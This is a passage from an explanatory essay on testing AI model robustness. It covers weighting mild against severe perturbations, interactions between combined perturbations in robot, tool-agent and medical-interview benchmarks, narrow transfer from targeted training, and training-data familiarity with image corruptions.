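Spelling mistakes are common in real prompts and extreme corruption is presumably rare, so someone improving a language model might reasonably work on spelling mistakes first. *Brittlebench* tested word-level changes such as typing errors and extra spaces. The most harmful of these lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points over six sets of multiple-choice questions, and GPT-5's by 9.3 points. Both models have since been superseded, but losses of that size on everyday input would affect far more users than a failure on extremely corrupted text.

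This reply relies on the fact that if severe conditions make up a share $q$ of all tasks, failures under those conditions can add at most $q$ to the overall failure rate. Suppose model A meets mild conditions in 990 tasks out of 1,000 and severe ones in the other 10. It fails 10% of the mild tasks, which is 99 failures. Failing every severe task would raise the total only to 109.

Model B succeeds on 61% of severely perturbed tasks, compared with 30% for Model A, but it fails 28% of mildly perturbed ones. Over the same 1,000 tasks, B would fail about 281 times and A about 106 times. If all failures are equally serious, A is the better choice.

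But some failures do more harm than others. A robot that loses control in smoke could injure somebody, which is worse than dropping a parcel in ordinary light. With these figures, B becomes the better choice once a failure at the severe level does more than about 57 times as much harm as one at the mild level. That ratio is high, but not implausible where lives are at risk.

The best reason to treat mild results as important in their own right is that mild conditions can be much more common than severe ones. A test that skipped straight to severe conditions would miss those results. If the tester knows that severe conditions are rare, the severe score can be nearly irrelevant to the average failure rate. But when the harm from a severe failure could outweigh everything else, the tester needs the severe score, and a pass at medium severity can't replace it.

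### Rewriting "the model is robust"

All four replies are easier to assess when the original claim is specific. "OpenVLA-OFT is robust" leaves out the perturbation, its strength and the standard. *LIBERO-RIG* gives enough information to make a more specific claim. When the software rotated the controller's commands, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded at the rates below, each from 2,000 episodes on 40 tasks.

| Rotation | Success | Cautious 95% interval | Against an 80% pass mark |
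|---|---|---|---|
| 2 degrees | 96% | 85–99% | Pass |
| 5 degrees | 94% | 82–98% | Pass |
| 10 degrees | 79% | 64–89% | Undecided |
| 15 degrees | 54% | 39–68% | Fail |
| 25 degrees | 15% | 7–29% | Fail |

The intervals are cautious because they treat the 40 tasks as only 40 independent trials. They use the Wilson formula, which works better than the ordinary standard error when a score is near 0% or 100%. Resampling the tasks would probably give narrower intervals and might make the result at 10 degrees conclusive.

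The verdict depends as much on the pass mark as on the data. If the mark were 90%, the intervals at 2 and 5 degrees would both include it, so neither level would be a clear pass. Each perturbation family also needs its own claim, since success with a moved camera follows a different curve. Zlotnikov and colleagues warn that testing only one type of disturbance would have misranked their person-following robots.

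With the 80% mark, an accurate claim would be: "In simulation, on these 40 tasks, OpenVLA-OFT is partly robust to rotated commands. It meets an 80% pass mark at 2 and 5 degrees, with 94% success at 5 degrees (95% interval 82–98%). It fails at 15 and 25 degrees, and the result at 10 degrees is undecided."

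## What a pass at every level leaves untested

Suppose a robot controller meets an 80% pass mark at every severity level of every perturbation family in a test. It could still fail when two of those perturbations occur together, or when it encounters a kind the test left out. It may also have passed only because its training data contained the same perturbations. Adding harsher levels to the same families wouldn't reveal any of these problems.

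### Two perturbations at once

A model can pass tests with two perturbations separately but fail when they are combined, even if they don't interact. Suppose a controller succeeds in 97% of clean runs and in 85% of runs with either perturbation alone, which is enough to pass. Each perturbation reduces its success rate to 87.6% of the clean rate. If the two cause failures independently, both together reduce it to 87.6% of 87.6% of the clean rate, or about 74%, which is too low to pass.

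If the perturbations interact, the true figure will be higher or lower than this prediction. Most graded tests can't detect an interaction, because testing combinations takes so many runs. *LIBERO-RIG* changes one property of the robot's hardware at a time. Its 11 properties form 55 pairs, which give 1,375 combinations at five levels per property. Testing them all with the benchmark's usual number of episodes per setting would take about 2.5 million episodes per model, nearly three times as many as the study ran for all nine models together.

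Zheng and colleagues tried five pairs in their tool tests, at medium and severe levels, with 16 cases for each model, pair and level:

- vaguer tool descriptions and distracting context in the request
- neighbouring tools that look alike and competing answers in the output
- unfamiliar tool names and an unavailable service
- contradictory instructions and competing answers in the output
- missing details in the request and conflicting results from several attempts

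The table gives average success over the five pairs and seven models. The last column is a rough prediction from the other averages, assuming the two perturbations cause failures independently.

| Level | Easier one alone | Harder one alone | Both together | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 0.887 | 0.621 | 0.448 | 0.56 |
| Severe | 0.722 | 0.292 | 0.200 | 0.22 |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that a model's success under a pair of perturbations can't be predicted from the harder one alone. That is correct, but it isn't in itself evidence that the perturbations interact, because a pair should usually be harder than either perturbation by itself. Better evidence comes from the medium level, where success was about 11 points below the prediction that assumes the two perturbations act independently. At the severe level, that prediction was nearly right.

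The worst interactions were in the two pairs with competing answers in the tool's output. An agent that is already unsure which tool to use, or what the user wants, has less information for choosing between those answers.

In two cases, however, the success rate was higher with two perturbations combined than with the harder of the two alone. The difference was 0.114 for vaguer descriptions and distracting context at the severe level, and 0.077 for missing details and conflicting results at the medium level. Zheng and colleagues suggest that floor effects or more obvious signs of failure may explain these differences, and don't count them as gains in robustness.

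A more obvious failure message could explain the second result, because that pair changes the runtime conditions, but not the first, because that pair involves no runtime message. A floor effect can hide further harm, but it can make a loss look like a gain only if chance also plays a part. That is quite possible here, because each of these figures comes from only 112 runs. The standard error of the combined score could be nearly 5 points, before counting any error in the score it is compared with.

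These five pairs were also selected from the 73 possible pairs across the four groups of perturbations. The researchers left out pairs that reduced nearly every model's score to zero, and pairs whose perturbations make no sense together. If a service returns an error, for example, there may be no output left to corrupt. The averages therefore don't describe combinations in general.

### The observed-to-expected ratio

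Luo and colleagues measured interactions directly in their simulated medical interviews. If two patient behaviours reduce accuracy independently, the expected accuracy with both is $\text{Acc}_A \times \text{Acc}_B / \text{Acc}_{\text{clean}}$. Dividing the observed accuracy by this gives

$$\frac{O}{E} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{both}} \times \text{Acc}_{\text{clean}}}{\text{Acc}_A \times \text{Acc}_B}.$$

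A ratio of 1 means the combination does as much harm as the separate results predict, and a ratio below 1 means it does more.

DeepSeek V3.2 diagnosed 74.1% of cooperative patients correctly, 54.1% of patients who fabricated and 72.9% of incoherent patients. Based on these separate results, its expected accuracy for patients who were incoherent and also fabricated was $54.1 \times 72.9 / 74.1 = 53.2\%$, or about 45 of the 85 cases. It diagnosed 24 correctly (28.2%), so the ratio of observed to expected accuracy was 0.53.

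The researchers tested six pairs, all at the extreme level. The table shows the results for all five models together.

| Pair | Average accuracy | Observed/expected |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication and withholding facts | 40.2% | 0.81 |
| Fabrication and incoherence | 40.9% | 0.70 |
| Fabrication and denial | 37.4% | 0.78 |
| Withholding facts and a domineering attitude | 67.3% | 1.09 |
| Withholding facts and incoherence | 69.2% | 0.97 |
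| Withholding facts and denial | 60.0% | 0.99 |

All three pairs with fabrication did more harm than expected, and the other three did about as much as expected. This result doesn't depend much on the formula used to calculate the expected harm. For example, fabrication alone caused a loss of 22.4 points and incoherence alone caused a gain of 2.4, so adding the two predicts a loss of 20 points, but the observed loss for the pair was 37.9.

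The result for incoherence is the most useful for a tester. No model did significantly worse with patients who were only incoherent, so anyone looking at single perturbations would have dropped that family as harmless. But incoherence combined with fabrication gave the lowest ratio of all. Perhaps rambling answers make an invented symptom harder to check, though the study doesn't test this.

Luo and colleagues also looked at cases that a model had diagnosed correctly with a cooperative patient and with each behaviour separately. When two behaviours were combined, the models failed 35 to 44% of these cases in pairs that included fabrication and 11 to 16% in the other pairs. Some of those failures are presumably due to chance, since a model may ask different questions when it repeats an interview.

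Models that can handle two problems separately can still fail when the problems occur together. All five models correctly diagnosed the patient with positional vertigo when he only fabricated and when he only withheld facts. When he did both, four of the five diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain. He had exaggerated how long the vertigo lasted and withheld the facts that would have corrected his account. Qwen 3.5 Plus got the right answer by asking whether the vertigo had started just after he moved his head, for example by rolling over in bed.

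Combining perturbations can also shrink the differences between models. With cooperative patients, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right in 90.6% of cases and Qwen 3.5 Plus in 69.4%. With patients who both fabricated and were in denial, all five models scored between 35% and 40%.

The researchers skipped combinations of moderate behaviours because these behaviours had little effect alone. But the incoherence result shows that a small effect alone doesn't reliably predict a small effect in a pair.

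### Training that helps with only some perturbations

Developers often respond to a poor robustness score by training the model on the perturbations that caused it. Its scores can then improve greatly even if it hasn't become more robust to anything else.

*LIBERO-RIG* includes a good test of this. Fei and colleagues had created a controller called OFT-Plus by training the OpenVLA-OFT design further on perturbed scenes, including ones with moved and turned cameras. OpenVLA-OFT and OFT-Plus do almost equally well on the normal set-up. The next table gives their average success across the five levels of each change.

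| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | OFT-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.966 | 0.970 |
| Main camera moved | 0.590 | 0.787 |
| Main camera turned | 0.701 | 0.867 |
| Main camera's field of view | 0.874 | 0.922 |
| Wrist camera moved | 0.730 | 0.723 |
| Robot's base displaced | 0.589 | 0.608 |
| Table raised or lowered | 0.803 | 0.785 |
| Commands rotated | 0.673 | 0.663 |
| Commands too strong or weak | 0.910 | 0.911 |
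| Command rate changed | 0.661 | 0.653 |

OFT-Plus gained 20 points when the main camera was moved and 17 when it was turned. In the families listed below the main-camera ones, and in the two not shown here, the controllers differ by less than 2 points. Testing only the main camera would have suggested a large gain in robustness, and adding more severe camera levels would not have corrected that impression.

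The benefit of visual training seems narrower than the researchers conclude. They say it doesn't help with faults that don't change the camera images, such as rotated commands. But OFT-Plus was also hardly better at handling a twisted wrist camera or a displaced base, which both change the images. The training had varied the main camera but not the wrist camera, so learning to cope with a moved main camera apparently didn't carry over to the wrist camera.

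This comparison covers only two controllers, so it can't show that robustness never transfers. But there was no clear gain in eight of the eleven families, which is strong evidence that a tester shouldn't assume it will.

A model's design can also protect it from one family of perturbations and leave it exposed to another. Rotated commands hardly affected X-VLA, but it averaged only 0.295 when the camera was moved. Because it commands target positions, it can correct an error at the next step, whereas small errors may accumulate in a controller that commands one movement after another. This ability to correct errors doesn't help if the model misjudges where the target is. Cosmos Policy had the second-highest average over the 11 families, but the lowest score of the eight fully tested models when the command rate changed (0.419). The researchers suspect that training on video with a fixed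 frame rate tied its movements to that rate, although their evidence comes from only two such models.

### Corruptions that models have already seen

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C to test classifiers on unfamiliar damage. That worked while most classifiers trained on ImageNet's fairly clean photographs, but many later models trained on huge web collections that include plenty of blurred, foggy and compressed photographs. Li and colleagues argue that ImageNet-C therefore no longer tests how models handle unfamiliar damage.

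They offer three kinds of evidence. First, they searched LAION-400M, a large collection of web images, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found similar pictures. This shows that such pictures are present, but not how common they are.

They also found that scores on ImageNet-C had levelled off. Average accuracy stayed near or above 60%, with little decline from the mildest level to the harshest. On their own test, LAION-C, accuracy fell much faster. Among nine models trained on a web collection, the standard deviation of scores was about 27 points on LAION-C, compared with an average standard deviation of about 10 on other tests of unfamiliar images. However, these scores don't show whether LAION-C is harder because its pictures are less familiar or because they contain less information.

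The third comparison measures similarity more directly. It uses the Fréchet inception distance, which summarises how a neural network encodes each of two collections of pictures and measures how far apart the summaries are. The distance was about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C and about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, so ImageNet-C is closer to what the models trained on, at least as that network encodes pictures.

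Together these make it likely that familiarity contributes to the high scores, but they don't show how much. To find out, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without the corrupted pictures. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems describes a project that separated LAION's natural photographs from its sketches and found that CLIP, a widely used model trained on web pictures and captions, owed much of its apparent generalisation to having seen similar examples. But that finding concerns the style of a picture, and corruptions could work differently.

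### Six artificial distortions

The table describes LAION-C's six distortions and gives accuracy on 16 categories, averaged over five levels. The last column gives the best result for each distortion among the specialised image classifiers in the paper's main table.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | GPT-4o | Best classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic of small pictures in matching colours | 50.8% | 58.0% | 42.8% | 53.6% |
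| Picture redrawn in short vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 45.4% | 58.2% |
| Shifted strips and colours, like a digital glitch | 71.0% | 78.7% | 65.1% | 78.2% |
| Checkerboard of lighter and darker squares | 53.1% | 63.4% | 80.1% | 98.6% |
| Overlapping geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 54.2% | 81.0% |
| Stickers cut from other pictures | 29.1% | 35.7% | 36.5% | 53.4% |

Li and colleagues tested 19 people in a darkened laboratory, showing each picture for 2.5 seconds and collecting 11,400 answers. Averaged over all six distortions, the best single classifier scored 67.5% and the average person scored 47.0%. The models led by the most on the checkerboard, shapes and stickers. On the other three distortions, the best people scored about the same as the best classifiers.

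The "best person" column is a fairly weak estimate of the best that people can do. Each person saw only two of the six distortions, so each entry is the best score among about six people, while the study compared 58 models. The models may also have reached their answers differently from people. Stickers cover about two-thirds of the object even at the mildest level, and the researchers suspect that some models used the background that was still visible. The pictures that people got wrong overlapped only moderately with those that the models got wrong.

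The distortions leave some information that a model can use. When the researchers trained one classifier further on about 336,000 pictures distorted in the same ways, its accuracy on the harshest vertical lines rose from 19.4% to 90.0%, and its average on the mosaics rose from 45.2% to 80.6%. These gains also show how much familiarity with a distortion can raise a score, which supports the original complaint about ImageNet-C. LAION-C will have the same problem if its distortions end up in training data, so the researchers ask developers not to train on it.

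Models also rank differently on the two tests. Among 40 models, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between ImageNet-C and LAION-C was 0.66, so about one in six pairs of models swapped order.

It is less clear whether LAION-C predicts how a model will cope with unfamiliar damage in the real world. One of its distortions turns an image into a mosaic of other photographs, which few cameras would produce, and the study doesn't compare its scores with failures in use. For an engineer who expects ordinary blur, a good score on that blur is still more relevant, even if the model learned to handle it in training.

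### Familiar damage can still be harmful

Some of ImageNet-C's corruptions are still difficult for models. *SwordBench* found that Gaussian noise visibly reduced CLIP's accuracy from level 3, and shot noise from level 4. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) reports that models that take both pictures and text are fairly robust to many common corruptions, presumably because their training data contain them. It tests noise, blur and snow because these still affect the models more.

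Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*. They tested six large image models from OpenAI and Meta with nine kinds of everyday editing, such as compression and changes in brightness, and found them generally not robust. They mainly measured changes in the numbers a model uses to represent a picture, which can shift without changing the final answer. But the edits also lowered accuracy in later tasks such as classification.

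The general-purpose models in the LAION-C study, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, date from 2024, so their scores don't show how current models would do. *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026) tested a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, on transcribing 170 diagrams, with mixed results on familiar kinds of damage.

| Condition | Exact transcriptions |
|---|---|
| Clean | 167 |
| Lighter blur | 165 |
| Heavier blur | 167 |
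| JPEG quality 30 | 153 |
| JPEG quality 10 | 160 |

Blur made almost no difference, but compression at quality 30 lowered the score by 8.2 points, too much to put down to chance. The heavier compression at quality 10 seemed to do less harm, though the difference is only seven diagrams. The model has almost certainly seen many JPEG files, since they are everywhere on the web, but familiarity with a type of damage evidently doesn't guarantee good performance on every task. Transcribing a diagram is less forgiving than recognising a frog, because a single misread label can spoil the transcription.

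### Choosing families and combinations

No test can cover every perturbation and combination, but a tester with a particular use in mind can leave most of them out. Maintenance logs, error reports and samples of real inputs show which conditions occur, how severe they get and which occur together.

Tests of combined conditions could start with those that share a cause. For example, a knock to a robot can both move its camera and spoil the calibration between camera and arm. At level 2 of *LIBERO-RIG*, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 85% of the time with a moved camera and 94% with rotated commands, compared with 97% under clean conditions. If the two faults affect success independently, it should succeed about 82% of the time with both. Even a small interaction between them could push that rate below an 80% pass mark, so this pair is well worth testing.

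A tester should also look for pairs of perturbations in which one removes what the model uses to cope with the other. Agents cope with an unfamiliar tool name by reading the tool's description, so the obvious pair to try is an unfamiliar name with a vague description. Zheng and colleagues didn't try this pair, because each of their five pairs combines perturbations from two different groups, and names and descriptions belong to the same group.

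How often a combination occurs also matters. Luo and colleagues cite research in which 60 to 81% of patients said they had withheld relevant information from clinicians, and exaggeration or fabrication occurred in 15 to 50% of assessments, depending on the setting. Those figures include much milder behaviour than that of the study's extreme patients, so we can't tell from them how often a model would face the worst pair. They are still a good reason to test the two behaviours together before anyone relies on such a model.

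If the records are detailed enough, the tester can draw several hundred real situations at random and reproduce each one with all its perturbations at once. With 500 independent draws, the margin of error on the average success rate is at most about 4 percentage points. This takes far fewer tests than covering every pair, but it is a poor way to test rare conditions. A combination that occurs once in 1,000 tasks has a 61% chance of not appearing in the sample, so dangerous rare combinations need separate tests.

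Records of past use can't show what a model will do in unrecorded conditions. To test this, the tester can hold back at least one perturbation family that the developers haven't trained on or used to choose between versions. The wrist camera served this purpose for OFT-Plus. Once developers see the score, they can train for that family, so the tester needs a new one for the next test.
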